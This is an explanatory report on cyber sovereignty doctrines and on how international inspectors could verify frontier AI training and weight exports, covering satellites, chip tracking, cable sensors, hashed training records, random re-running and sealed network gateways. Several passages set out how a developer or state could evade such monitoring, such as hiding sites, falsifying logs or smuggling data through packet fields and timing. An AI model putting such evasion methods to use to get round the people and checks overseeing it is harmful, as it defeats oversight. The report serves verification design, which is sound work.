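# Network sovereignty and international inspection of frontier AI training and model exports

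## What do states claim when they claim sovereignty over their networks?

Network sovereignty is a state's claimed right to govern the networks, data and online activity on its territory without outside interference. Chinese officials, who have done the most to promote the idea, usually call it "cyber sovereignty" in English. For most of its history, the claim concerned websites, telecoms companies and spying. It now applies to artificial intelligence too, because the most capable AI models are trained in very large data centres, all of which are on some state's territory, and an international agreement on AI would probably involve foreigners checking what happens inside them.

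"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Developers train these models on thousands of specialised chips in a data centre. During a training run, the chips process text and other data and repeatedly adjust a long list of numbers, the model weights, until the model predicts the data well. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in the run, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common rule of thumb estimates it as six times the number of weights times the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. Meta reported that Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, has 405 billion weights and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives roughly 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The training used up to 16,000 Nvidia chips. Such a run occupies a large facility for weeks or months, but the resulting weights fit on a portable drive. Llama's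 take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Whoever holds the weights can run and modify the model. Meta let anyone download them, which makes Llama an "open-weight" model.

No treaty on frontier AI exists, but an enforceable one would probably require three things of states. The first is on-site inspection, in which foreign or international inspectors visit a data centre under agreed rules. The second is compute reporting, a duty to tell an authority about large training runs or large clusters of AI chips. The third is export controls on weights, which forbid developers to send the most capable models abroad or require a licence to do so. Inspection and reporting both serve verification, the process by which parties to an agreement check one another's compliance. The state showing that it complies is called the prover, and the state or body checking is called the verifier. Export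 controls are meant to prevent a model that is restricted in one country from becoming available without restrictions in another.

### Where the doctrine comes from

*Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes how governments, China most of all, asserted control over an internet that early enthusiasts had thought immune to it. It reports that China's Great Firewall, which filters foreign sites, and its restrictions on service providers drove out Google and Yahoo. In 2010 the State Council, China's cabinet, declared in a white paper that the country's internet fell under Chinese sovereignty. *CCP Cyber Sovereignty Contains Lessons For AI's Future*, a critical history from the Jamestown Foundation, identifies that white paper as the point when the idea moved from academic debate to policy.

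States agree on part of the doctrine. In 2013 a UN group of government experts from fifteen countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed that state sovereignty applies to what states do with information and communications technology (ICT, the UN's term for computers and networks) and to their jurisdiction over ICT infrastructure on their territory. A group from twenty countries repeated this in 2015. A data centre is ICT infrastructure, so under this wording the state where it stands has jurisdiction over it.

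Xi Jinping asked for much more in *Remarks by H.E. Xi Jinping President of the People's Republic of China* (2015), his speech opening the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, China, that December. He argued from the sovereign equality of states in the UN Charter that each country has a right to choose its own path of cyber development, its own regulation and its own internet policies, and to take part in international governance on an equal footing. He also said that no country should pursue "cyber hegemony" or interfere in the internal affairs of others. Because he called for international rules that all parties accept, he was disputing who writes the rules rather than whether they should exist.

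China set out the doctrine most fully in a paper to the UN on sovereignty in cyberspace. The paper dates from December 2021, according to *National position of the People's Republic of China (2021)*, a page kept by CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited research centre. In the paper, China defined sovereignty in cyberspace as the "internal supremacy and external independence" of states over the ICT infrastructure, entities, activities and data within their territories. It called this a legally binding principle, which some other governments dispute.

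### Four claims under one phrase

China's paper divides network sovereignty into independence, equality, jurisdiction and defence. That list has no separate heading for data crossing a border, which includes exported model weights. A slightly different division into four claims therefore suits an AI agreement better: jurisdiction over infrastructure at home, control of data that crosses the border, freedom from foreign operations inside the network, and an equal voice in making the rules.

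Jurisdiction at home covers the power to make laws for networks, administer them and try cases in court. China asserts this power in its Cybersecurity Law, passed in 2016 and amended in October 2025. In CSET's translation, *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), Article 1 lists "cyberspace sovereignty" among the things the law is meant to safeguard, along with national security and the public interest. Article 2 applies the law to anyone who builds, operates, maintains or uses a network in the country, and Article 3 places cybersecurity work under the leadership of the Communist Party. The 2025 amendment added an Article 20, under which the state supports AI research, builds up computing power and training data, and strengthens risk monitoring and security supervision. The law that asserts cyberspace sovereignty therefore now also covers AI computing power, though Article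 20 doesn't mention foreigners. According to a translator's note, the Chinese term for "within the People's Republic" excludes Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan, so an agreement that borrowed the law's wording would not cover a data centre in Hong Kong.

This jurisdiction also extends beyond the border. In the 2021 paper, China claimed "necessary and reasonable" jurisdiction over ICT activities abroad that have a genuine and substantial connection to the state concerned. The Library of Congress, in *China* (2026), reports that the amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, covers more people and conduct outside China than the old one did. This weakens any objection in principle to foreign laws that reach into China, although Beijing can still dispute how far a given law reaches.

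Russia's "sovereign internet" law, which President Putin signed on 1 May 2019, makes the bluntest claim to control data at the border. The Internet Governance Project's *a closer look at the sovereign runet law* (2019) describes its provisions. Roskomnadzor, the communications regulator, keeps registries of the lines that cross the state border and of the exchange points where networks hand traffic to one another. It can take central control of traffic routing if it sees a threat to the stability of the Russian internet. Operators must install equipment that counters threats and filters traffic. The law also creates a national domain name system, the directory that turns a site's name into a numerical address. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, a Council of Europe body, the rules leave "threat to security" undefined and let the authorities block traffic without going to court.

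The law's supporters in the Duma, Russia's lower house, denied that they wanted to cut the country off. Kurinnyi, a Communist deputy, replied that the law's main purpose was to control information flows across the border, and that if safety were the aim, copying the domain name infrastructure would have been enough. His argument was stronger, since the equipment blocks prohibited sites even when nobody is threatening the network. The Internet Governance Project questioned whether the law could work, because it thought the drafters had a telephone network in mind.

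The claim to freedom from foreign operations grew in large part out of fear of the United States. In 2006 and 2007, people in Russia's Security Council were already worried that Washington could switch off Russia's domain names. The Internet Governance Project calls this a misconception, arguing that ICANN, the American-based body that coordinates the names, would lose all credibility if it obeyed such an order. Surveillance was a better-founded worry, and Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about the US National Security Agency gave advocates of cyber sovereignty their best evidence. In the 2021 paper, China set out the rule that no state may access another's ICT infrastructure "without permission" or use ICT to spy on another. The permission condition matters for AI because it distinguishes an inspector whom the host government has admitted from an intelligence service that taps the same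 building from abroad.

The claim to an equal voice is easy to overlook because it has little to do with cables. China, Russia and the other members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization sent the UN General Assembly a draft code of conduct for information security in 2011 and a revised one in 2015, according to a separate Chinese position paper. In 2018 Russia, with Chinese support, set up a second UN working group on cyberspace to rival the expert group, which the Jamestown Foundation describes as American-led. At Wuzhen, Xi objected to letting one party make the decisions. The 2021 paper adds that states should not use superior technology and facilities to interfere with how others exercise sovereignty. For a country that imports its chips, this last point may matter more than any claim about inspectors.

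### Which demand touches which claim

An AI agreement would press on these claims unevenly.

| | On-site inspection | Compute reporting | Export controls on weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jurisdiction at home | Strongly: foreign officials work inside a domestic facility | Moderately: the state must compel its own companies to report, on terms it agreed with others | Moderately: the state must police its own developers under common rules |
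| Control of data at the border | Only through what inspectors take away | Only through the figures in the report | Directly: weights are data, and the control decides whether they may leave |
| Freedom from foreign operations | Strongly if inspectors attach equipment or keep watching remotely; otherwise little | Hardly, if the state files its own report | Hardly, unless the exporter keeps a way to reach into the model or the chips abroad |
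| Equal voice | Who appoints the inspectors, and whose sites they visit | Who sets the threshold and who reads the reports | Who decides which models to hold back, and from whom |

People who call sovereignty an obstacle have inspection in mind, and inspection does conflict with the most sensitive sovereignty claims. Compute reporting is much less intrusive. If a ministry collects the figures from its own country's companies and passes on a total, no foreigner gets access to the network, and the state complies by exercising its own jurisdiction.

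Export controls are an unusual case because one state's exercise of sovereignty can look to another like a violation of sovereign equality. A government that stops its own developers from sending weights abroad is controlling its own border, as the doctrine says it may. The complaint comes from the country that wanted the model and had no say in the decision. The argument changes again if the exporting state tries to govern what happens to the model after delivery, because its law then reaches into another country's jurisdiction.

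Demands that a state admit inspectors, report its training runs and license its exports all raise the question of its equal voice in making the rules, as well as its jurisdiction at home. Careful technical design does not help settle the question of equal voice, because a state could meet all three demands and still object that others had drafted the rules without it.

### From cyber sovereignty to "sovereign AI"

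China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs applied the doctrine to AI in *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). It asked suppliers of AI products to respect the sovereignty of the countries they serve and to obey their laws. It said that all countries, whatever their size, strength or social system, have equal rights to develop and use AI. It also opposed "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI and unilateral coercive measures that disrupt the supply chain. The clear target was the United States, which had already restricted the sale of advanced chips to China. But the ministry also called for testing and assessment based on risk levels, for AI that people can review, monitor and trace, and for UN discussions on an international institution to govern AI. These requests suggest that China did not reject all outside oversight.

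In July 2026 the ministry went further, presenting "digital sovereignty" as the successor to the principle of cyber sovereignty in *China Releases Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance* (2026). *China's Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age* (2026), which went to the first plenary meeting of the UN's Global Mechanism, a new permanent forum on how states use ICT, claims for each country the right to choose its own path in AI and its own AI technologies, products and services, without pressure to take sides. Jia Guide, China's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, had used much the same definition earlier that month, as Zhang (2026) reported in *China calls for inclusive AI development, rejects pressure to choose sides*. In the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *China's cyber governance stance hailed* (2026), Xin Yanyan of Fudan University said more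 directly that the principle's practical value lies in dismantling "small yard, high fence" barriers, a reference to the American slogan for strict controls on a short list of technologies.

At Wuzhen, Xi spoke mainly of a country's right to regulate its own internet. The 2026 version of the claim adds something close to a right to buy and sell, which conflicts with export controls much more directly than with inspection. The ministry even repeated its call for global standards and a system for testing the risk levels of large AI models. It did not say who would run the tests or whether the testers would need to enter a data centre, so the passage leaves room for international inspection but does not endorse it.

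"Sovereign AI" is a looser phrase that can refer to a right or a capacity. Two Chinese scholars, Zhao Jun and Li Wanzhen, defined AI sovereignty in 2020 as the right of countries to regulate AI internally as they see fit. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips, uses "sovereign AI" to mean a nation's ability to develop AI infrastructure while protecting its culture and language, according to the Jamestown Foundation. Tanner and colleagues define AI sovereignty as a spectrum of strategies that strengthen a country's ability to make its own decisions about AI, short of full self-sufficiency. They add that in Chinese usage sovereignty belongs to the state, while Europeans use "digital sovereignty" more broadly to mean choice and agency across society.

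The two meanings of sovereignty, as a right and as a capacity, lead to different complaints about an agreement. Inspection limits a state's rights by letting outsiders look, while export controls limit its capacity. Nearly every country is vulnerable to limits on capacity. Tanner and colleagues conclude that full AI sovereignty is infeasible for almost any country, because minerals, energy, chips, data, models and skilled people come from too many places. India, Japan and the United Kingdom are strong in several of these layers but depend on other countries for the rest. A government in that position may well object less to inspection than to losing a supplier.

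The United States rejects the doctrine of network sovereignty. The first Trump administration's 2018 National Cyber Strategy accused rival states of hiding behind notions of sovereignty while violating other countries' laws. Russian legislators then cited American cyber strategy as the main reason for their own sovereign internet law. American practice has been less consistent. In a 2006 passage that Tanner and colleagues quote, Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu grouped the United States with China and Europe as powers using coercion to build the internet each wanted. On AI, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert central control over the technology. American officials do not call this sovereignty, but it would have much the same effect on an international inspector seeking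 access to a data centre in Virginia.

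## What would inspectors of AI training need to see, and could they be kept from seeing more?

An inspector inside that data centre in Virginia would learn little by looking around. The chips sit in closed cabinets and look the same whether they are training a frontier model, answering customers' questions or forecasting the weather. To tell these apart, the inspector needs some information about the code and data on the chips, which the owner wants to protect. The weights are worth stealing, the training methods are trade secrets, and the customers may include armed forces. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, calls this the transparency-security trade-off. States believe that the openness they need to prove compliance also makes them less secure.

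A state could violate an agreement that limits training in three main ways. It might run an undeclared data centre, which other states would have to find from outside because the state would not invite inspectors there. It might leave a training run at a declared site out of its reports, but the site's log would then fail to account for some of the chip-hours used. Or it might report the work but describe it falsely, for example by logging a training run as customer service. Repeating the recorded work would expose this by producing a different result.

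### What outsiders can see without permission

Satellites are the least intrusive way to monitor AI training, because the watching state needs no consent. They are the best-known example of what arms-control treaties call national technical means, a state's own ways of watching others without entering their territory. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate that satellites can reliably detect sites that draw at least about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100s. Researchers use the H100, an Nvidia chip, as a unit of computing power, so a site with fewer but faster chips can also count as 10,000 "H100-equivalents".

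Satellites can identify a data centre by its cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s needs rows of cooling towers or large water chillers, which look unusually large beside a building of only 2,000 square metres. At 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or a supermarket. At 100 chips, the installation fits in a 12-metre container. The 10-megawatt limit comes from a single open-source test, in which a program recognised every data centre above that size and missed all four below it, though intelligence agencies may well do better.

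Running at 40% of their rated speed, 10,000 H100s would complete the 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations used to train Llama 3.1 405B in under four months, so a site slightly too small for reliable detection could have trained one of the strongest open-weight models of 2024. That detection limit also assumes the owner isn't hiding the site. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) point out in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that a state could build underground and release the heat into a large body of water. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult.

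Electricity records can narrow the search, because a data centre draws nearly the same amount of power around the clock, while most commercial buildings use less at night. But cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power, and the US government has counted 137 of them in the United States, some as large as 500 megawatts. A verifier also needs the local power company's cooperation, or a spy inside it. Wasil and colleagues suggest estimating how many operations a site performed from its energy use, but they expect this to reveal only large violations.

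Supplier records are more promising because few companies make the parts. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory used with them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) therefore recommends tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret buildings. This intrudes little on the sovereignty of the state being monitored, since most of the records are in other countries. It works less well for chips from China's own growing industry, and badly for chips already sold.

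The research group Epoch AI has tried to trace the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it matched 15.7 million to an owning company but located the facilities for only 15% of the total. Of the remaining 4.5 million chips, it attributed 1.12 million to China without naming the owner. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace most of the remainder and leave about a million unaccounted for, which sets a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. Meta needed only 16,000 chips for Llama, so that bound is not very reassuring.

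### What changes once inspectors are inside

Cameras are the simplest equipment that needs the host's consent. Inspectors would count the chips at a declared site and install cameras to make sure that none are moved to a hidden site. Scher and Thiergart say this could begin immediately if states granted access. However, the cameras couldn't show what the chips were computing.

Sensors on the cables come closer to that. During training, chips constantly exchange large updates, whereas chips used to answer questions mostly send out short pieces of text. Scher and Thiergart propose using this difference to limit what a site can do. For example, a group of 128 chips would have fast connections among themselves but only a slow link to everything else, fast enough for text but too slow for a large training run spread over many groups. Inspectors would have to check the wiring and keep watching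 it, but they would never need to see the code. But researchers are looking for training methods that need less communication, and each success makes the limit less effective.

A visit lets inspectors confirm that the cameras, seals and cables are as the host described them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of verification methods, rates physical inspection as "currently deployable" but notes that it is labour-intensive and cannot be continuous. The survey also cites a four-level scale for AI audits whose top level combines short-notice visits, destructive testing of sample hardware and constant monitoring for deception. The scale's creators consider that level infeasible for now. A visit alone is poor at catching unreported training, and Wasil and colleagues think inspectors would probably need chips that log their own activity.

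Interviews with staff are the most intrusive method, although they involve no equipment. Engineers can build a sensor that measures only power, but they can't limit what an employee remembers, which may include the model's design, customers' names and internal budget disputes. Interviews can reveal any of the three violations, and states could start them quickly, but they work less well if staff lie convincingly. The number of people to interview is at least manageable. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that wants a halt to the development of superintelligence, roughly estimates that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff.

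### How the main proposals combine these methods

No single method covers all three violations, so every serious proposal combines several. Most of the technical methods that Scher and Thiergart review need years of research, but they point out that a state can make up for some of what is missing by letting inspectors stay on site. An early agreement would therefore probably intrude more on a state's sovereignty than a later one.

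*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six layers of verification. One uses security features built into the AI chips. Two use separate devices, which are taps that copy the data passing between chips and sensors that measure things like power. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence agencies. The scheme covers only work that occupies thousands of chips for months, so it would not affect most universities and small companies. In principle, each layer could verify compliance by itself if states built it fully, and anyone cheating would have to defeat all six.

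The taps and the sensors are not fully independent, because both need a secure computing cluster to analyse what they collect, and a flaw in that cluster could disable both. Baker and colleagues say that many of the devices do not exist yet or have never faced a determined attacker, and that it will probably be possible to evade the chip and device layers until research advances. For now, inspectors would have to rely on the layers that depend on people.

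Harack and colleagues try to make their proposals robust by assuming the worst. They assume that developers will be able to spread training over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, and that better algorithms may quickly increase what a given amount of compute can do. They also assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that a treaty may have to regulate even that work in detail. They then judge which kinds of agreement states could verify now, and which they could verify after five years of serious effort.

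| Example of an agreement | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Sharing AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Pooling resources for an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detecting and responding to computational emergencies | No | Maybe |
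| Regulating computations in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulating AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The political limit in the top rows is that the state sending the knowledge or chips must be willing to risk their misuse. An agreement on frontier training belongs in the row on computations in data centres, where the answer changes from "no" to "yes". That "yes" is a forecast, and it depends on states funding the work before there is a treaty that uses it.

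MIRI has gone furthest towards a legal text. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains a draft treaty with a commentary on each article. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a fortieth of what Llama 3.1 405B used, and require approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. States would have 120 days to declare every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth in 2025). They would update the register every 90 days and accept continuous monitoring at those sites. If the monitors could not establish what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

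The draft treaty intrudes on sovereignty much more than the Oxford proposals do. For each run that needs approval, an American and a Chinese inspector would both have to be at the facility and agree in writing before training began. Either could block the run, so a Chinese inspector could prevent training in Virginia. The treaty's technical body would also get supervised access to all the training code and data.

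The draft protects secrets unevenly. Inspectors may not carry data or storage devices out of the building, but the state must give the technical body copies of the model on request, including the finished version. The technical body must then pass everything it receives to the United States and China. Taken literally, this would give each country's approved models to its main rival. The damage would be limited, because no new model trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP would be legal, and Scher and colleagues leave the details of monitoring to annexes that negotiators would still have to write. But a government would have good reason to object to the passage as written.

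For suspected hidden sites, the draft provides for challenge inspections, which are visits to places that a state has not offered for inspection. The host would have to open the site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. However, each inspection needs the consensus of an executive council whose first members are the United States and China, so either could block a visit to its own territory. Even so, Baker and colleagues note that parties to an agreement can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, or make it a violation in its own right.

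### How a state could prove its case without showing its data

Under the most protective designs, a verifier needs to know only that the owner's account of a training run is true and that the run obeys the rules. Computers can check both without showing the data to a foreign official, provided that the owner commits to its account early enough.

The commitment relies on a hash, a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. Even a slight change to the file changes the hash completely, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the file. An owner can therefore give the verifier only the hash today and the file next year, and the verifier will know that it is the same file.

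During a training run, the owner would save a copy of the model at regular intervals, along with the code and data used between copies. The owner hashes each segment, meaning the training between two consecutive copies, as the run proceeds and gives the hashes to the verifier. Later, the verifier picks some segments at random. For each one, a computer starts from the copy saved at the beginning of the segment and repeats the training with the recorded code and data. If the result doesn't match the next saved copy, the record is false.

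Somebody has to run that computer, and neither side will want to send its model to a computer the other side runs. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that the parties would build, maintain and guard together. The owner would send it the selected segments in encrypted form. The verifier would send its tests, and may also want to keep some of them secret so that the owner can't prepare for them. The centre would repeat the segments, apply the tests and release only the results.

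Inspectors would also need to know whether the hashes cover everything that happened at the site. Harack and colleagues describe two ways to ensure this. The first uses "confidential computing", which some leading AI chips already offer. It keeps data hidden from the machine's owner during processing and can produce evidence of which program ran. The second leaves the chips unchanged and puts verification hardware on the network, where it records a hash of all the traffic. States could use both, so that a hidden flaw in one would not ruin the whole system.

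*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed design for the network version. A gateway on every cable between the data centre and the outside world calculates a hash of everything that goes in or out, and sends only the hashes to the verifier. The owner has to keep the original data for as long as the agreement requires, in case the verifier later asks for a check.

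A dishonest owner might try to smuggle information past the gateway. The owner could hide a message in the spare fields of data packets or encode it in the length of the pauses between packets. The gateway therefore rewrites those fields and changes the timing. Some of the replacement values have to be random, so the two sides generate them together by a "coin-flip" procedure that neither side can control.

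The owner might suspect that the gateway secretly sends more than hashes, so Cankaya and colleagues put a passive optical splitter on the line to the verifier. The splitter divides the light in the cable so that the owner gets an exact copy of whatever the verifier gets. The owner can recalculate each hash and confirm that nothing else went out.

Cankaya and colleagues designed the gateway mainly for the traffic of a chatbot service, and it would not directly reveal a secret training run inside the building. It is meant to stop the results of such a run from leaving by cable. But a finished model fits on a portable drive, so inspectors would also need to control what leaves through the doors, which the design does not cover. Taps on the cables between the chips could detect the training itself, and the researchers say they are working on those.

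The gateway is also still only a design. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. Other researchers have built some of the components, including a version of the packet-rewriting equipment made from ordinary network switches. Nobody seems to have published a field trial of a complete system in a working AI data centre. No government has announced a trial either, which is odd given how cheap the device would be. Baker and colleagues list pilot programmes and attacks by friendly testers among the work still to do.

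### How many segments does the verifier need to check?

A verifier can check random segments of a training run instead of repeating the whole run, which would take as much compute as the original. Suppose that 5% of an owner's segments are false and the verifier checks 60 at random. Each check has a 95% chance of missing the false segments, so the chance that all 60 miss is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. The verifier therefore has about a 95% chance of catching at least one false segment.

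According to Cankaya and colleagues, if a share *p* of the records is false and the verifier checks *k* records, the chance of catching at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The total number of records hardly matters as long as it is large, so a long run needs no more checks than a short one. The verifier does need many more checks when a smaller share of the records is false. To have a 96% chance of catching an owner who falsifies only 0.1% of them, it needs about 3,200 checks.

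How much computation a site could hide by falsifying 5% of its records depends on the site's size. A cluster that performs 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations could hide 1.9 × 10²⁴ of them this way, almost twice the limit for a whole training run in MIRI's draft treaty. To have a 95% chance of catching a hidden run of exactly 10²⁴ operations there, the verifier would need about 112 checks. It would need more than 11,000 to catch a run of 10²² operations, the level at which the draft requires approval. Verifying strict limits on small runs therefore takes many checks at large sites.

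The example assumes that the owner commits to all the hashes before learning which segments the verifier will choose, cannot influence that choice, and hands over every segment the verifier asks for. The records must also cover all the work on the chips, because sampling cannot find a run that was never logged. Scher and Thiergart therefore combine re-running with "compute accounting", in which the verifier adds up the confirmed work and checks that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden run.

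The arithmetic also assumes that a check always recognises a false segment. Two honest repetitions of the same AI computation can differ slightly, because chips round numbers and may add them in a different order. The verifier has to tolerate small differences, and a cheat could try to hide within that tolerance. If each check recognised a false segment only half the time, 60 checks would catch the 5% cheat with a probability of about 78% instead of 95%. An owner could also log a forbidden run accurately, and only the tests in the neutral data centre would show that it broke the rules.

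### Four objections to the designs

Governments will first object to who makes the verification equipment. If an American company builds it, China will suspect a hidden function, and the United States will suspect equipment built by a Chinese company. Harack and colleagues think this problem nearly rules out new features inside AI chips. Nobody can examine the full structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it, and the companies that design such chips guard their methods closely. Even if both sides accepted a new design, the new chips would take years to replace the old ones.

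Devices outside the chip are an easier case. They don't need to be fast or advanced, so the parties could make them together in an older factory where both can watch, and Harack and colleagues think this could take as little as several months. Cankaya and colleagues remove the need for any processor that both sides trust by having each side rely on its own components and use the optical splitters to check the other's.

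This is a good answer for the gateway but only a partial one for the neutral data centre, which must repeat AI training and so needs real AI chips from some manufacturer. Guards and isolation would make it hard for a doctored chip to send secrets out, but they would not stop it from reporting that a false segment was true. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order", and Harack and colleagues list a roadmap for building such a centre as research still to be done. These designs leave the problem of trusting hardware unsolved, though they limit it to one building instead of every AI chip in the country.

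If developers can use distributed training to build a frontier model across many small sites, inspectors who watch only the largest sites could miss it. Scher and Thiergart think that clusters of perhaps 5,000 chips could jointly carry out a large run, and a state that wanted to cheat would have a strong reason to split up the work. They propose tracking chips wherever they are and slowing the connections between groups of them. MIRI's draft treaty would also ban research into decentralised training methods that would work outside monitored facilities.

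These replies are technically reasonable, but they make inspection more intrusive. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that the world has 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, the power that 100 H100s need. Not all of them contain AI chips, but a lower limit will still bring inspectors to universities and ordinary companies more often. Scher and colleagues would reduce visits by moving small clusters into larger monitored buildings and letting their owners use them remotely. The state would then have to compel its own citizens to move their property, which is a larger use of its powers than filing a report.

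Any fixed limit becomes less effective as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10,000 H100s to train today would need about 1,100 in two years and about 120 in four, for a run of the same length. The training site would shrink from one that satellites can reliably find to one that looks like any other commercial building. A single discovery can speed this up. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone saved about two years' worth of compute.

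Continually lowering the threshold only postpones the problem. Koopmanschap and Barten find that monitoring known chips and tracking new ones still work when the threshold falls, but the search for hidden sites stops working. MIRI proposes restricting the research itself, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) catalogues 28 mechanisms for checking such restrictions. The draft treaty would let American and Chinese officials place auditors inside high-risk organisations and interview researchers, though the home government could oversee the interviews. It would also have the authorities monitor where certain researchers work.

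This would slow the decline in the compute needed, but it would put researchers' secrets at serious risk. Hashes and sealed gateways can protect a data centre's secrets because they let inspectors verify a claim without seeing the content behind it, but nothing comparable exists for a researcher's ideas. A state that accepted inspection of its chips might reasonably refuse inspection of its scientists, and it would then have to accept that the agreement would last only a limited time.

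Military sites are the hardest case. A military data centre may hold targeting systems or decoded messages, and its location may itself be secret. Any government could hide a forbidden training run at such a site if the agreement exempts them, but many governments will not sign if it includes them. As a compromise, MIRI's draft proposes more automated checks and less physical access for foreign inspectors at sensitive facilities. This resembles managed access in chemical weapons inspections, where the inspected side can shield unrelated secrets.

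Harack and colleagues also suggest that states keep AI facilities away from other sensitive equipment, so that inspectors have less to see by accident. They further suggest studying data centres built into containers, which monitors would verify before an army moved them to an undisclosed location. This idea is attractive because monitors could verify what a computer does without knowing where it is. But it still needs research, and an army would have to trust that the monitoring equipment did not reveal the data centre's location. Even in their optimistic forecast, they expect the verification of AI-enabled weapons to remain limited.

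### What would still leave the inspected network?

Suppose engineers solved these problems and a state chose the most protective design available, with gateways on the cables, random checks and a neutral data centre. No foreign official would read its code, training data or users' messages, but the state would still have to let some information out.

| What leaves | Who receives it | What it could give away |
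|---|---|---|
| The location of each declared site and the number of chips | The verifier | National AI capacity, and a list of targets in a war |
| Hashes of the traffic and the training records, with their times | The verifier | Possibly how busy the site is, but not the content |
| Selected segments of the records, in encrypted form | The neutral data centre | Nothing if the centre is secure; the model and its data if it is not |
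| The result of each check | The verifier and the owner | Whether the state complied, and whatever the agreed tests measure |

The selected training segments are the most sensitive item. To repeat a segment, the neutral centre needs the full set of model weights from the start of that segment. If the verifier chooses a segment near the end of the run, those weights will be very close to the finished model's. The design keeps the weights away from foreign officials, but they still have to leave the owner's network.

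Whether the weights also cross a border depends on where the parties put the centre. If it were on the inspected state's territory, the weights could stay in the country and only the hashes and results would go abroad. But the host would then control the land, power supply and roads around a centre that the other side has to trust. In a third country, neither party would have that advantage, but both would have to send their most valuable models abroad.

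## Does a state give up sovereignty by accepting foreign inspection?

In international law, a state that agrees to foreign inspection is using its sovereignty. The leading case concerns the British steamer *Wimbledon*, which reached the Kiel Canal in Germany in March 1921 with 4,200 tons of munitions and artillery stores for Poland. The canal authorities turned it away under neutrality orders that Germany had issued during the war between Poland and Soviet Russia. But the Treaty of Versailles required Germany to keep the canal open to the ships of every nation with which it was at peace. Germany argued that the treaty could not override its rights as a neutral power, which it considered an essential part of its sovereignty.

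In 1923, the Permanent Court of International Justice rejected the argument that a state abandons its sovereignty by accepting a treaty obligation. The judges agreed that a treaty restricts how a state exercises its sovereign rights, but they held that the right to enter into international engagements "is an attribute of State sovereignty". They also said that courts should read a doubtful limit on sovereignty narrowly, though never against its plain words. So if an AI treaty let inspectors "verify" a training run but didn't mention the code, the host would have a decent argument for refusing to show them the code.

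Without a treaty, foreign inspectors have no right to be on a state's territory. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the same court considered Turkey's prosecution of a French officer after a French steamer collided with a Turkish ship on the high seas, killing eight Turks. It allowed the prosecution because states have wide freedom to apply their laws at home to events abroad. But it held that a state may not exercise its power in any form on another's territory unless custom or a treaty permits it. A Chinese official therefore has no right to enter a data centre in Virginia and demand its logs, but a treaty could grant that right.

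In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the United States had armed rebels in Nicaragua and mined its harbours, and it cited Nicaragua's military build-up as part of its justification. The International Court of Justice called the build-up irrelevant, because international law sets no limit on a state's armaments except those that the state accepts "by treaty or otherwise". Since the law sets no general limit on weapons, it probably sets none on training compute either. The Court also said that a state is sovereign for the purpose of accepting limits on its sovereignty. A state therefore has no general duty to admit AI inspectors, but it is free to promise that it will.

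### What the host's permission covers

The Articles on State Responsibility, a 2001 text on when a state breaks international law, set out the effect of such a promise. Under Article 20, an act does not wrong a state that has validly consented to it. The International Law Commission, the UN body of legal experts that drafted the Articles, notes in its commentary that states consent every day to acts that would otherwise wrong them, such as an official inquiry by another state on their territory.

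A foreign state's act must stay within the limits of the host's consent. Permission for commercial flights does not cover aircraft carrying troops, and troops admitted for a fixed period may not stay longer. By the same logic, an inspector permitted only to count chips violates the host's sovereignty by copying the model weights. Breaking a minor condition matters less. The Commission notes that visiting troops do not become an army of occupation by failing to pay their rent.

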